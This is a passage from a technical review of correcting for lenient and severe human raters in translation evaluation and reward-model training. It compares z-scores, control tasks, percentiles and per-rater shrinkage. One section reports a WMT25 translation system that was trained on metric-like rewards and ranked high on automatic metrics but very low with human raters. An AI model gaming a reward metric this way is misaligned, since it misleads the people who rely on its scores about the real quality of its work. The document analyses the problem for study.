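An honest rater who scores only a few items on a scale from 0 to 4 might give each of them a 3. WMT discards anyone whose scores have a standard deviation of zero, which makes sense for 100 translations scored on a slider but here would exclude a rater who did nothing wrong. Z-scores also treat each step on the scale as equally large for a given rater, even though the step from 3 to 4 may mean "good" to "flawless" and the step from 0 to 1 "useless" to "nearly useless".

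#### Few ratings per rater

If a rater has given only two scores and they differ, the z-scores are always 0.71 and −0.71, whether the scores were 51 and 50 or 100 and 0. With more ratings, the rater's mean is still uncertain. If item quality has a standard deviation of 15 points and random error has a standard deviation of 20, as in earlier examples, a rater's scores have a standard deviation of 25. The standard error of the mean is then 7.9 points for 10 ratings and 2.5 points for 100.

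Subtracting such a mean can add more error than it removes. If raters' offsets have a standard deviation of *τ* points, subtracting each rater's mean starts to help when the number of ratings per rater is greater than about

$$n = \left(\frac{25}{\tau}\right)^2$$

That is about 6 ratings if *τ* is 10, 25 if *τ* is 5, and 156 if *τ* is 2. With fewer ratings, shrinkage offers a compromise by moving uncertain estimates toward the average of all raters.

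#### Drift

A single mean is also wrong for a rater whose standards change. If someone's scores average 80 in the morning and 70 in the afternoon for equally good translations, subtracting the overall mean of 75 leaves the morning scores 5 points too high and the afternoon scores 5 points too low.

Knowles and Lo found a small change of this kind within documents. Some of WMT's quality-control documents mixed damaged sentences with intact ones, and the same rater also scored the intact ones in an undamaged document. Intact sentences before the first damaged one scored about 0.3 points higher than in the undamaged document, while those after it scored 1.9 points lower. The damaged sentences apparently made raters slightly harsher on the sentences that followed, although English to Japanese did not show this pattern.

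Standardizing each task separately would adjust for changes in a rater's standards, but it would not distinguish a task with weak translations from one the rater scored harshly. It can even reverse a rater's own judgments, since a 70 in one task may end up above a 75 in another. Knowles and Lo compared raters' raw scores with their task-by-task z-scores and found rank correlations as low as 0.76, though most were above 0.9. They leave open whether raters change their standards as they encounter better or worse translations.

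### Adjusting scores with a shared control task

Both papers propose calculating each rater's mean and standard deviation from a control task:

1. Have every rater score the same fixed set of items.
2. Calculate each rater's mean and standard deviation from those scores alone.
3. Use these two numbers to standardize all the rater's other scores.

The two equally strict raters who scored different systems might each have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 15 on the control task. One rater's scores of 90, 85 and 80 would then become 1.33, 1 and 0.67, and the other's scores of 60, 55 and 50 would become −0.67, −1 and −1.33. The systems would be 2 standard deviations apart, which is the original gap of 30 points.

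In 2022, 100 control segments made up less than 3% of the median English-to-Chinese rater's work but 11% of the median English-to-Japanese rater's. The organizers must also record which tasks came from the same person.

Knowles and Lo recommend choosing control items that include human translations as well as good and bad machine output. A set with only excellent and terrible translations would push everyone's scores to the extremes and show little about how raters use the middle of the scale. A control task also doesn't help with the rater who stayed between 83 and 87, because that rater's standard deviation would still be tiny.

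Licht and colleagues avoid that risk by correcting only the offset. They wanted to compare translation quality across languages, for which ordinary z-scores are useless. If each language has its own raters, standardization gives every language an average of zero, however good or bad its translations are. Their raters used a scale from 1 to 5, and the procedure had these steps:

1. Collect 1,000 machine translations into English, each paired with a human translation of the same sentence. Choose pairs that cover the whole range of quality and on whose scores several earlier raters agreed.
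2. Have raters for every language score these pairs as well as the translations in their own language. This is possible because all of them know English.
3. For each language, take the median of the raters' scores for each control pair, then average the medians.
4. Subtract this average from the agreed average for the control set.
5. Add the result to all the scores for that language.

They also describe a correction that includes scale, using human translations in each language as a second fixed point. Suppose the agreed average for the control set is 3.0 and human translations should average 4.8, but one language's raters give averages of 3.2 and 4.6. The straight line that corrects both is

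$$f(x) = 1.29x - 1.11$$

It lowers a 2 to about 1.5 and raises a 5 to about 5.3, above the top of the scale. This version depends on human translations being equally good in every language. That is doubtful because human translations at WMT25 averaged 92.6 for Bhojpuri and 9.6 for Maasai, although different raters scored the two languages.

Licht and colleagues report that calibration brought system scores closer to automatic metrics and to their expectations about which languages would be difficult. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since expectations can be wrong and metrics have biases. They also acknowledge that comparing two English sentences is a different task from comparing a foreign sentence with its translation. A rater could be lenient in one task and severe in the other.

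The method would suit a company whose reward-model data come from separate groups of German speakers, Japanese speakers and programmers. All three groups could score a common set of English answers to everyday questions. The correction would be less reliable for programmers if they judge code more strictly than prose.

### Percentiles instead of z-scores

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonEdit*, used percentiles to prepare human scores for a reward model. The model judges written critiques of edited images, such as an explanation of why an edit has left the lighting inconsistent. Five trained raters scored 113,898 critiques from 1 to 5 for logic, accuracy and usefulness. Chen and colleagues excluded one rater who gave mostly high scores with almost no variation. They then processed the other four raters' scores in four steps:

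1. For each rater and each score *x*, find the share of that rater's scores that are *x* or lower.
2. Replace this share with the midpoint between it and the share for the next lower score. The result, *P*<sub>j</sub>(*x*), is the share of the rater's scores below *x* plus half the share equal to *x*.
3. Average the raters' percentiles for each critique.
4. Convert the average to the value that has the same percentile in a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

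In symbols, with Φ<sup>−1</sup> for the last conversion and *P̄*<sub>i</sub> for the average percentile of item *i*,

$$\text{target}_i = \Phi^{-1}(\bar P_i)$$

Suppose a lenient rater gives half of all items a 5, while a severe rater gives only a tenth of them a 5.

| Score | Lenient rater: share of items | Lenient rater: percentile | Severe rater: share of items | Severe rater: percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
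| 5 | 50% | 0.75 | 10% | 0.95 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.35 | 30% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.10 | 40% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0% | None | 20% | 0.10 |

The lenient rater's 5 and the severe rater's 4 both become 0.75. An item with those two scores averages 0.75 and gets a training target of 0.67, while an item with a 5 from both raters averages 0.85 and gets 1.04. The midpoints in step 2 are necessary because a score of 5 would otherwise always have a percentile of 1, and the normal distribution has no finite value at that percentile.

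Chen and colleagues chose the percentile method because their raw scores were not normally distributed, which they say violates an assumption of z-scores. In fact, a z-score can be calculated for any distribution with some variation. But when raters' distributions have different shapes, the same z-score can correspond to different percentiles, and the percentile method corrects that. It also does not require the steps on a five-point scale to be equally large.

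They report that the method did slightly better than raw scores or z-scores in leave-one-out correlations, which presumably compare each rater with the others. Better agreement between raters may not produce a better reward model. Their data were also ideal for the method, because every rater scored every critique.

Percentiles can fail in the same way as z-scores when raters score separate sets of items. The scores of 90, 85 and 80 for one system and 60, 55 and 50 for the other would receive identical percentiles. Percentiles require raters' items to have the same distribution of quality, which is stricter than requiring the same mean and spread. They also discard the size of differences between scores. If a rater gives scores of 95, 94 and 10, the percentile of the 94 is exactly halfway between the other two.

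### What WMT does now

WMT's organizers stopped using z-scores in 2023, citing the problem that Knowles had found. They acknowledged that raw scores were also flawed because raters use the scale differently, and tried to limit the effect by spreading the systems evenly across raters. In 2022 they had also begun trying to have every system scored on the same segments. They collected control tasks for every language pair they evaluated in 2023 and described these tasks as a promising way to normalize scores in future.

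Two years later, Kocmi and colleagues were still using raw scores. In 2024 they averaged the scores within each kind of text and then across the kinds, and in 2025 they took a plain average over all of a system's segments. They had control tasks from every rater in 2025, but their formula for the official scores does not correct for the rater.

This leaves some room for error when systems have similar scores. English to Ukrainian had only two raters, and its top three systems averaged 90.3, 90.0 and 89.5. If the raters' offsets differed by 10 points and one rater scored 55% of the first system's segments but 45% of the third's, the 0.8-point gap between those systems would be off by 1 point. WMT reports the three systems as tied.

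### Choosing a method

The following steps can help someone who already has a set of scores to choose among these methods:

1. **Check for rater identifiers.** Without them, as with the published HelpSteer data, use raw scores.
2. **Check whether one rater scored all the outputs being compared.** If so, and only their order matters, raw scores are enough because the offset cancels.
3. **Look for items that all raters scored.** If there are enough of them, use them to correct each rater's offset. Correct the scale as well only for raters who used a reasonable part of it and whose scores correlate with those of others.
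4. **If there are no shared items, check how raters got their items.** Z-scores and percentiles are suitable if each rater received a similar mix at random and scored at least several dozen items. Use z-scores for scores spread over a long scale, and percentiles for a coarse scale or for scores crowded at one end.
5. **If raters chose their own items, as in PRISM, or received very different ones, keep the raw scores.**
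6. **Test the result.** Remove the best or worst system, repeat the adjustment, and see whether the remaining systems change places. For reward-model data, remove the responses of one language model instead. If the order changes much, the adjustment is probably removing real differences in quality.

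## What standardization changes in the trained reward model

WMT standardized scores to rank systems. A reward-model developer uses scores as training data, so standardizing them matters only if it changes what the model learns. It often changes nothing for plain comparisons, the most common kind of training data. The effect depends on who scored the two responses and which loss the developer uses.

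### When one rater scored both responses

Suppose rater *j* scores two responses to the same prompt, and *t*<sub>j</sub> is the standard deviation of all the rater's scores. Standardizing subtracts the same mean from both scores, so the mean cancels in the difference:

$$z_{1j} - z_{2j} = \frac{s_{1j}-s_{2j}}{t_j}$$

Standardization divides a rater's scores by a positive standard deviation, so the response with the higher score still ranks higher. A developer who turns the scores into "chosen" and "rejected" labels gets the same labels with or without standardization, and training on them with the same settings produces the same reward model. In PRISM, for example, standardization would not change any labels.

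Standardization can still change which pairs the developer keeps. Suppose the developer drops pairs whose raw scores differ by less than 10 points. A 15-point preference from a rater with a standard deviation of 20 stays in, though it is only 0.75 standard deviations. An 8-point preference from a rater with a standard deviation of 5 drops out, though it is 1.6 standard deviations. If the developer standardized the scores and used a cutoff of one standard deviation, the first pair would drop out and the second would stay in.

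### Losses that use the size of the preference

Some developers also use the margin *M*, the amount by which one response beat the other. They can multiply the Bradley-Terry loss by the margin, so that clear preferences count more, or subtract the margin inside the loss, so that the model must put a larger gap between the two rewards:

$$L_{\text{weighted}} = -M \log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad L_{\text{shifted}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - M)$$

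Standardization divides each rater's margins by that rater's standard deviation, which can reverse the preference the model learns even though every label stays the same. Suppose two raters score responses A and B. The first has a standard deviation of 20 and scores A 30 points higher than B. The second has a standard deviation of 5 and scores B 10 points higher than A. The standardized margins are 1.5 in favor of A and 2 in favor of B. The table shows the difference in reward, A minus B, that best fits these two judgments.

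| Loss | Raw scores | Standardized scores |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted by the margin | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| Shifted by the margin (raw points divided by 10) | 1.00 | −0.25 |
| Squared error on the scores | 10 points | −0.25 standard deviations |

The weighted loss is lowest when A's reward minus B's reward equals the logarithm of the ratio of A's margin to B's margin, which is log(30/10) for raw scores and log(1.5/2) for standardized ones. For the shifted loss and squared error, the best reward difference is half the difference between the two margins. All three losses favor A with raw scores and B with standardized ones, while the plain loss produces a tie with either.

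Squared error is also the only one of these losses that depends on a rater's offset. If one person scored all the responses to a prompt, the offset raises or lowers the rewards for those responses equally. This is harmless in itself, because the policy chooses responses, not prompts, but it does harm if the reward model attributes the offset to the wording of the response. In the earlier example of the lenient rater and the cooking answers, the policy might start bringing up food in answers about other topics.

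A rater's scale affects the policy more directly. Let β be the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The best possible policy under that penalty multiplies the original odds of one response over another by

$$e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$$

If a rater's wide scale doubles the reward differences on some prompts, the effect is the same as halving the penalty on those prompts. Standardization changes the unit of reward from points to standard deviations, so a developer who compares training on raw and standardized ratings has to adjust the penalty coefficient β as well. Otherwise, the comparison will mostly show the effect of a stronger penalty.

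### Two ways a label can flip

Standardization can change plain Bradley-Terry labels when different raters scored the two responses. Suppose response A gets 75 from a rater with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, and response B gets 60 from a rater with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20. A wins by 15 points on the raw scores. The z-scores are −0.5 for A and 1 for B, so B wins after standardization.

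The correct label depends on how much of the 40-point gap between the raters' means comes from differences in their severity and how much from differences in the responses they received. Ignoring the difference in scale, B is better if severity accounts for more than 15 of the 40 points.

Standardization can also flip a label when every rater scored both responses, if the developer averages the raters' scores before choosing a winner.

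| Rater's standard deviation | A minus B, raw | A minus B, standardized |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 40 | −40 | −1 |
| Average | −10 | 0.33 |

B wins on the raw average because the third rater's 40-point preference for B outweighs the other two raters' preferences for A. After standardization, each preference counts as one standard deviation, so A wins, as it would in a majority vote. This improves the result if the third rater always exaggerates, but it is a mistake if that rater's standard deviation is large because they regularly catch errors that others miss, and they alone noticed a dangerous error in A. NVIDIA averaged several raters' scores for HelpSteer2, so standardizing them first could have flipped some labels.

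| How the developer got the pair | Plain Bradley-Terry | Loss with margins | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater chose a response | No scores to standardize | Margins change if the rater gave degrees of preference | Not applicable |
| One rater scored both | No change | Same winner, different margin | Targets change, but their order does not |
| Different raters scored each response | Winner can flip | Winner and margin can change | Order of the targets can flip |
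| Several raters scored both, then averaged | Winner can flip | Winner and margin can change | Order of the targets can flip |

Correcting for offsets may repair fewer labels than these examples suggest. Suppose one response is truly 10 points better, the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 20 points, and raters' offsets have a standard deviation of 10. If one person scores both responses, the worse one gets the higher score about 36% of the time. If two people score one each, this happens about 38% of the time. A perfect correction for offsets would therefore fix only 1 or 2 labels in 100, because random error causes most of the mistakes. But the mistakes caused by an offset can consistently favor one language model over another. If a severe rater scored most of one model's responses, the reward model may learn to give lower scores to that model's style.

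### A translation system trained on standardized ratings

Researchers trained a reward model on standardized ratings well before chatbots became popular. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) compared ratings with pairwise choices at each stage, from collecting judgments to improving the translation system. An earlier attempt to learn from 148,000 ratings on a five-star scale by users of an online shop had failed. Similar methods had worked with simulated feedback, so the researchers suspected that the users' ratings were unreliable.

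The new study used two systems to translate German sentences from TED talks into English, and selected 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but different in quality. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5. Fourteen students chose the better translation in each pair or marked "no preference". A quarter of the items appeared twice to show how consistent each person was.

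Kreutzer and colleagues then trained two reward models on these judgments, one on ratings and one on choices. For the ratings model, they standardized each person's scores, averaged them for each translation, rescaled the averages to between 0 and 1, and trained with squared error. For the choices model, they used the Bradley-Terry loss with the share of raters who preferred each translation. They added 90,000 translations with automatic scores to both training sets to keep the models from memorizing the few human judgments.

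| Result | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 raw, 0.28 standardized | 0.24 |
| Raters' average agreement with their own earlier answers | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Agreement between the most consistent raters | 0.51 (8 raters, standardized) | 0.39 (5 raters) |
| Reward model's correlation with closeness to a human translation | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| The same, trained on the most consistent raters | 0.23 | 0.13 |
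| BLEU after reinforcement learning, from 27.0 before | 28.1 | 27.8 |

The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha. BLEU measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. Standardization significantly increased agreement on ratings, but the difference in self-consistency between ratings and choices was not significant. The reward model trained on ratings also improved the translation system more than the one trained on choices.

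These results don't show that standardization caused the improvement, because Kreutzer and colleagues never trained a reward model on raw ratings. The ratings and the pairwise choices also came from different people, the reward models trained on them used different losses, and there were 800 rated translations but only 400 pairs.

Their figures suggest that standardization would have had a small effect. Krippendorff's alpha falls when one person scores everything higher than another. But if all the students rated the same translations, as the design suggests, these differences shifted every translation's average by the same amount and could not change the order. Standardization would then have changed only how much weight each student's scores had in the average. Keeping only the eight most consistent raters raised agreement far more than standardization did, from 0.28 to 0.51, but the reward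 model's correlation rose by only about 0.01 and BLEU stayed at 28.1.

Even replacing the human ratings with perfectly consistent ones made little difference. Kreutzer and colleagues trained another reward model on automatic scores for the same translations, calculated from human references, and the resulting system reached 28.2 BLEU. The reward model had only 800 translations to learn from, which probably limited it more than the raters did. When the system received an automatic score for every new translation directly, without a reward model, it reached 32.5 BLEU, although this version had the advantage of training on a score much like the one used to test it.

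Few developers followed their example of measuring reliability first. A later review, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), notes that researchers had promoted pairwise preferences for summarization and language modelling without evaluating how reliable those preferences were.

### Raw and standardized scores in learned translation metrics

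Learned translation metrics do much the same job as reward models. They take a source text and a translation, sometimes with a human reference, and predict the score a person would give. Their developers can use many years of WMT ratings, and some have used both the raw and standardized versions.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes MetricX-25, a metric whose developers first trained Google's language model Gemma 3 on z-scores from direct assessment. They then trained it on a mix of MQM scores and raw direct-assessment scores rescaled to MQM's 0-to-25 range. A label in the input indicates which kind of score to predict. This order makes sense if standardized scores are better for initial learning from many raters, but the model must finish by learning the scale on which WMT will test it. The description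 includes no comparison with a version trained on raw scores alone.

COMET-22, another widely used metric, was trained on direct assessments that WMT collected from 2017 to 2019 and on a separate set of rated translations. Lavie and colleagues do not say whether the training scores were raw or standardized.

The WMT25 results give no clear support to either choice. At segment level, the organizers measured how often a metric ranked translations of the same source in the same order as a human rater, with an allowance for ties. COMET-22 scored 0.539 and MetricX-25 scored 0.530. chrF, which compares character sequences with a reference translation and is not trained on ratings, scored higher than both at 0.554. Lavie and colleagues suggest that difficult texts, longer segments and a wider range of languages may have contributed to this unusual result.

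WMT (2025) tested metrics on predicting the ESA or MQM score, depending on the language pair. Lavie and colleagues did not normalize the human scores, because their measures depend on rankings. That reasoning holds for an adjustment that keeps all the scores in order, but per-rater standardization can reverse the order of two scores from different people, as in the 75 and 60 example. WMT25 did not guarantee that the same person scored every translation of a source, so standardizing could have changed some of the rankings used to test the metrics.

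The entry rankedCOMET replaces COMET-22's scores with values based on their rank within each language pair, which preserves their order. Segment-level accuracy stayed at 0.539. Agreement on the ranking of systems, which depends on averages and therefore on the size of each score, rose from 0.709 to 0.716 for the 14 language pairs with references. For the two pairs without references, agreement was 0.592, compared with 0.605 for the unadjusted version submitted by the same team.

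In 2026 the task of predicting a score for each segment continued, with human annotations from contrastive ESA. According to WMT (2026), teams that predicted only error marks would also get a score by formula. The formula starts at 100 and subtracts 10 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one, with a minimum of 0, so one major and two minor errors give 85. A human rater who marks the same errors still chooses a score on the slider, so the metric has to match scores from people who may disagree about how much those errors matter.

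### Larger and more consistent preferences

Since standardization changes margins more often than labels, it matters whether the size of a preference affects training. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, argue that reward models learn better from pairs with large differences of similar size. They start from the fact that most datasets have one label per pair. If a share *p* of raters would prefer the first response, the ideal loss counts both opinions in proportion, but a single label counts only one of them. When the label favors the first response, the two losses differ by

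$$(1-p)\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the difference in reward. Lin and colleagues square this gap and average it over the dataset. They then separate the average into one factor for *p* and another for Δ, and conclude that the error is small when *p* is high on average and varies little.

Separating the factors is valid only if they are unrelated, and here they are not. In the Bradley-Terry model, *p* equals σ(Δ), so the gap is

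$$\frac{\Delta}{1+e^{\Delta}}$$

The gap is 0 at Δ = 0, rises to about 0.28 near Δ = 1.3, and falls to 0.24 at Δ = 2 and 0.07 at Δ = 4. It is therefore small both for pairs with large differences and for pairs with almost no difference. The formula supports keeping clear preferences, but it doesn't show that close pairs do harm.

The experiments provide better evidence. Lin and colleagues trained an initial reward model on HH-RLHF, used it to calculate the difference in reward between the two answers in each pair, and kept only the pairs with the largest differences. They trained a new reward model on these pairs and used it to train a policy. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random subsets of the same size. GPT-4 then compared each policy's answers with the preferred answers in the test data.

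| Starting model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best subset with large differences | Share of pairs kept in that subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained directly on pairs | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

The percentages are the policies' win rates. Lin and colleagues picked the best subset size after seeing the results, which makes both kinds of subset look better than if they had chosen the size in advance. The advantage over random subsets still appeared at nearly every size they tried. Performance fell when they kept too few pairs, which they attribute to the reward model learning an oversimplified preference.

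Much of the gain may come from removing wrong labels. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. It agreed with the original label 83% of the time for the fifth of the pairs with the largest differences, but less than 50% of the time for those with the smallest. Filtering probably removed many mistaken labels, along with some that recorded a reasonable minority opinion.

The filter used score differences from a reward model, which puts all pairs on one scale whoever judged them, so it does not test rater standardization. Filtering by the margins in raters' raw scores would favor pairs judged by people who spread their scores widely, and standardizing the scores would remove that advantage.

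The study also shows why pair accuracy is not enough to judge a training method. The Llama 2 reward models had similar pair accuracy when trained on random or filtered pairs, but the best win rates of the policies trained with them differed by up to 9 points. Standardized margins could likewise change the policy without changing how often the reward model picks the right response.

### Missing tests on language models

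None of these experiments measures how standardizing ratings changes a trained policy. Kreutzer and colleagues trained policies using standardized ratings only, and Lin and colleagues used plain labels throughout. Chen and colleagues compared raw and standardized scores only by the correlations between raters. Raj's PEBS comes closest, with a retraining experiment and a brief policy test, but these use corrections fitted to a reward model's output rather than standardized ratings.

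A direct test would be to train one reward model on raw ratings and another on the same ratings after standardization, then train a policy with each. The dataset would need rater identifiers and either several raters per response or different raters for different responses. The researchers would also have to choose a suitable penalty β for each reward model and have new raters compare the policies' answers without knowing which policy produced which answer.

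### A system that learned to please the metrics

Shy-hunyuan-MT, the WMT25 entry whose automatic and human rankings did not match, was trained on rewards similar to the metrics used in the automatic ranking, a problem that better treatment of raters would not solve. Its developers used reinforcement learning with two rewards, the learned metric XCOMET-XXL and scores from a language model prompted to rate translations. The automatic ranking combined five metrics, including a smaller version of XCOMET and two other language models with the same kind of scoring prompt.

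In the human evaluation that Kocmi and colleagues report, the system came joint first in only two of the 16 language pairs, Italian and Korean. The gap between its automatic and human results was greatest for Egyptian Arabic, where it ranked first in the automatic evaluation but human raters gave it an average of 3.2 out of 100, compared with 78.5 for the human translation. For Japanese, it fell to between eighth and twelfth in the human ranking. It still won ten language pairs among the entries limited to open models of at most 20 billion parameters.

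The Maasai results suggest that training on metrics is not the only cause of the mismatch. The organizers scored Maasai only with chrF++, a character-based metric, and the system still ranked first on that metric but sixth with human raters. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) had warned that the automatic ranking could favor systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations.

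Lavie and colleagues checked whether tuning systems to metrics made the metrics less reliable. They recalculated agreement with human rankings using only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. COMET-22's agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and MetricX-25's from 0.711 to 0.756, while chrF's barely changed. They advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from the company Cohere, reports that XCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human evaluation and uses a language model as the judge instead.

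Adjusting for severe and lenient raters would not have prevented this, because the metrics also fail where people agree. For Serbian, Lavie and colleagues tested how well a second rater and the metrics could identify translations that the first rater had scored below 10, many of them in the wrong alphabet. On a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, the second rater scored 86%, MetricX-25 49% and COMET-22 42%. MetricX-25 did badly even though its training included standardized scores.

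Reinforcement learning makes such errors worse because it favors whatever the metric overrates. Suppose a policy can choose among 100 equally good translations, and the metric's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest-scoring translation will be overrated by 12.5 points on average. If standardizing the training ratings reduced the metric's errors by a tenth, that average would still be 11.3 points.

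## Modelling each rater when each gives few judgments

Many people who rate chatbot responses rate only a few. HelpSteer3 has fewer than 19 published judgments per rater on average, and a correction based on so few scores can add more error than it removes. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which applies only part of each rater's correction and increases that part as the rater gives more scores. When raters choose between two responses, there is no scoring offset to correct, but similar methods can estimate how reliable each person's choices are.

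### How much of a correction to apply

Suppose a rater's scores average 12 points lower than other people's scores for the same items. Part of this gap may be severity and part of it chance. Shrinkage multiplies the estimated offset by a weight between 0 and 1:

$$w_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}, \qquad V_j = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_j}$$

Here τ² is the variance of the true offsets across raters, and *V*<sub>j</sub> is the sampling variance of rater *j*'s estimated offset. *V*<sub>j</sub> depends on *n*<sub>j</sub>, the number of ratings from rater *j*, and on σ, the standard deviation of a rater's scores after accounting for item quality and the rater's offset.

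If offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points between raters and scores have a standard deviation of 20 points within a rater, four ratings give a sampling variance of 400/4 = 100. The weight is then 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5, so the developer adds 6 points to this rater's scores instead of 12. With 36 ratings, the sampling variance is 11.1, the weight is 0.9 and the correction is 10.8 points. The next table gives the typical error that remains in a rater's scores because of the offset.

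| Ratings | Weight | No correction | Full correction | Shrunk correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| 19 | 0.83 | 10.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| 36 | 0.90 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

Shrinkage helps most when each rater has given few ratings and makes almost no difference after a few dozen. It also under-corrects raters who are unusually severe or lenient. After four ratings, for example, it corrects a rater who is 30 points too severe by only 15 points on average.

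The developer has to estimate both variances from the data. For example, the estimated offsets of raters who gave four ratings each might have a variance of 200, when chance alone would produce 100. Subtracting the 100 due to chance leaves 100 as the estimate of τ². If the subtraction gives a negative number, the developer sets τ² to zero and treats all raters alike.

### PEBS: a line for each rater

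Raj applied shrinkage to reward-model scores in PEBS, which stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. The reward model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on preference pairs from PRISM, the collection of slider ratings. PEBS leaves this model unchanged. For each rater, it fits a straight line that converts the model's reward into that person's likely score:

$$\hat s_{ij} = a_j\, r(x_i,y_i) + b_j$$

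It then moves each rater's slope *a*<sub>j</sub> and offset *b*<sub>j</sub> toward the averages for all raters, using a separate weight for each. Because the reward model supplies an expected quality for every answer, raters don't need any items in common. The correction therefore depends on the reward model being equally accurate on the answers each rater judges. If the reward model overrates legal advice, a rater who asks only legal questions will look severe.

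The PRISM estimates are close to the numbers in the example above. The standard deviation is about 10.8 points for the offsets and 23.5 points for scores around the fitted line. A rater with six ratings would get a weight of about 0.56 for the offset, and a rater with 46 ratings about 0.91.

Raj tested the method on the 1,394 raters who gave at least six ratings, fitting the lines on four fifths of each rater's scores and predicting the rest. The errors are root-mean-square, in points.

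| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| No calibration | 27.13 |
| One common line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Shrinkage reduced the error by 8.58% compared with the common line, but separate lines had already reduced it by 7.02%. A small additional gain is expected when each person has given dozens of ratings. The test was also fairly easy, because ratings from the same conversation could appear in both the fitting and the test data. When Raj held out whole conversations, the improvement fell to 5.88%. On that test P-GenRM, a method that groups similar users, achieved 8.13%.

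Raj repeated the test with fewer ratings per rater to find out how many the method needs. Shrinkage beat the common line from five ratings onward, whereas separate lines without shrinkage needed 20 just to match the common line. With about three ratings, shrinkage was worse than the common line. In theory, it should not be worse on average, but a line through three points is a poor starting estimate, and the variances in the weight formula are estimates too. Raj recommends using the common line until a rater has given five ratings.

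Even with all the data, predictions got worse for 392 of the 1,394 raters (28.1%). The method moves people with few ratings furthest toward the average, so it may work badly for them if they come from groups with unusual ways of scoring. Raj recommends checking such raters separately when their opinions matter for a decision.

### Where the gain did not carry over

The error fell by 9.66% on the harm ratings in PluriHarms, but only by 0.47% on MultiPref, where people chose among five degrees of preference. A formula had predicted a gain of almost 18% for MultiPref, though its predictions for four other datasets were accurate to within 0.2 percentage points. Raj attributes the mismatch to the coarse scale, which violates the method's assumption of normally distributed errors. A small gain is unsurprising in any case, because a rater's leniency cancels when they compare two responses, and the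 only offset left is a tendency to favor one side of the screen.

Some of the worst results came from a test on HelpSteer2, which has no rater identifiers, so Raj treated its five qualities, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters. With reward models trained to predict coherence, the method reduced the error for coherence by 42% on Phi-3-medium but increased it by 171% on Llama 3 8B and by 110% on Yi-1.5-34B. The result for Mistral-Small-22B was inconclusive. When Raj trained the same models to predict verbosity instead, the method reduced the error for coherence by 42 to 43% and increased the error for verbosity on all four.

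The two models that failed on coherence gave nearly the same score to every response. Raj treats this as a warning sign and does not claim it caused the failures, but it plausibly did, because a slope is hard to estimate when the reward hardly varies. The failures are a reason to check the spread of a reward model's scores before fitting lines to them. They are weak evidence about differences between people. In tests on PRISM and PluriHarms with three reward models, including one based on Llama, the method helped every time.

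### What is left when scores become pairs

If a rater's line slopes upward, it keeps responses in the same order, so PEBS cannot change which of two responses the reward model scores higher for that rater. Pair accuracy was 68.34% both with the common line and with shrinkage. One of the 1,394 slopes was slightly negative, which would reverse that rater's order, but this did not change the accuracy figure.

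Most of the gain on PRISM came from the offset, even though the offset cancels in any pair scored by one person, as it does in standardization. Correcting only offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, and correcting only slopes by 0.74%. The offset gain appeared even when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they contained no information about the responses. If someone's past scores average 50 and most people's average 70, that alone helps predict that person's next score. On PluriHarms, either correction alone increased the error, but the two together reduced it.

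Raj also reports a 5.7% improvement in the average Bradley-Terry loss on held-out pairs and attributes this to a minority of raters with unusual offsets. But PRISM participants scored both responses in their pairs, so their offsets should have cancelled, and the paper's appendix does not explain why they didn't. Slopes are a more likely source, because they change how confident the model is without changing its choice. If the rewards differ by 3 in favor of the response the rater rejected, the loss is 3.05, and halving the slope cuts it to 1.70. On a pair the model gets right by the same difference, halving the slope raises the loss only from 0.05 to 0.20. A rater whose choices often contradict the reward model can therefore have a much lower loss after the correction. The median pair hardly changed, which fits an improvement concentrated in a few confident mistakes.

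Raj relabelled the PRISM pairs according to the corrected rewards and trained new policies on them with direct preference optimization (DPO). Pair accuracy on people left out of training rose by 8.81 percentage points for Llama 3 8B, in one training run, and by 12.90 points for Mistral 7B, averaged over seven runs. Raj does not name the baseline for these gains. If the baseline policies were trained on the original labels, the relabelling itself may explain the gains. Except for one rater with a negative slope, the corrected and uncorrected rewards rank each rater's two responses in the same order, so they would produce the same new labels. A baseline trained on pairs relabelled with the uncorrected rewards would show whether PEBS contributed to the gains.

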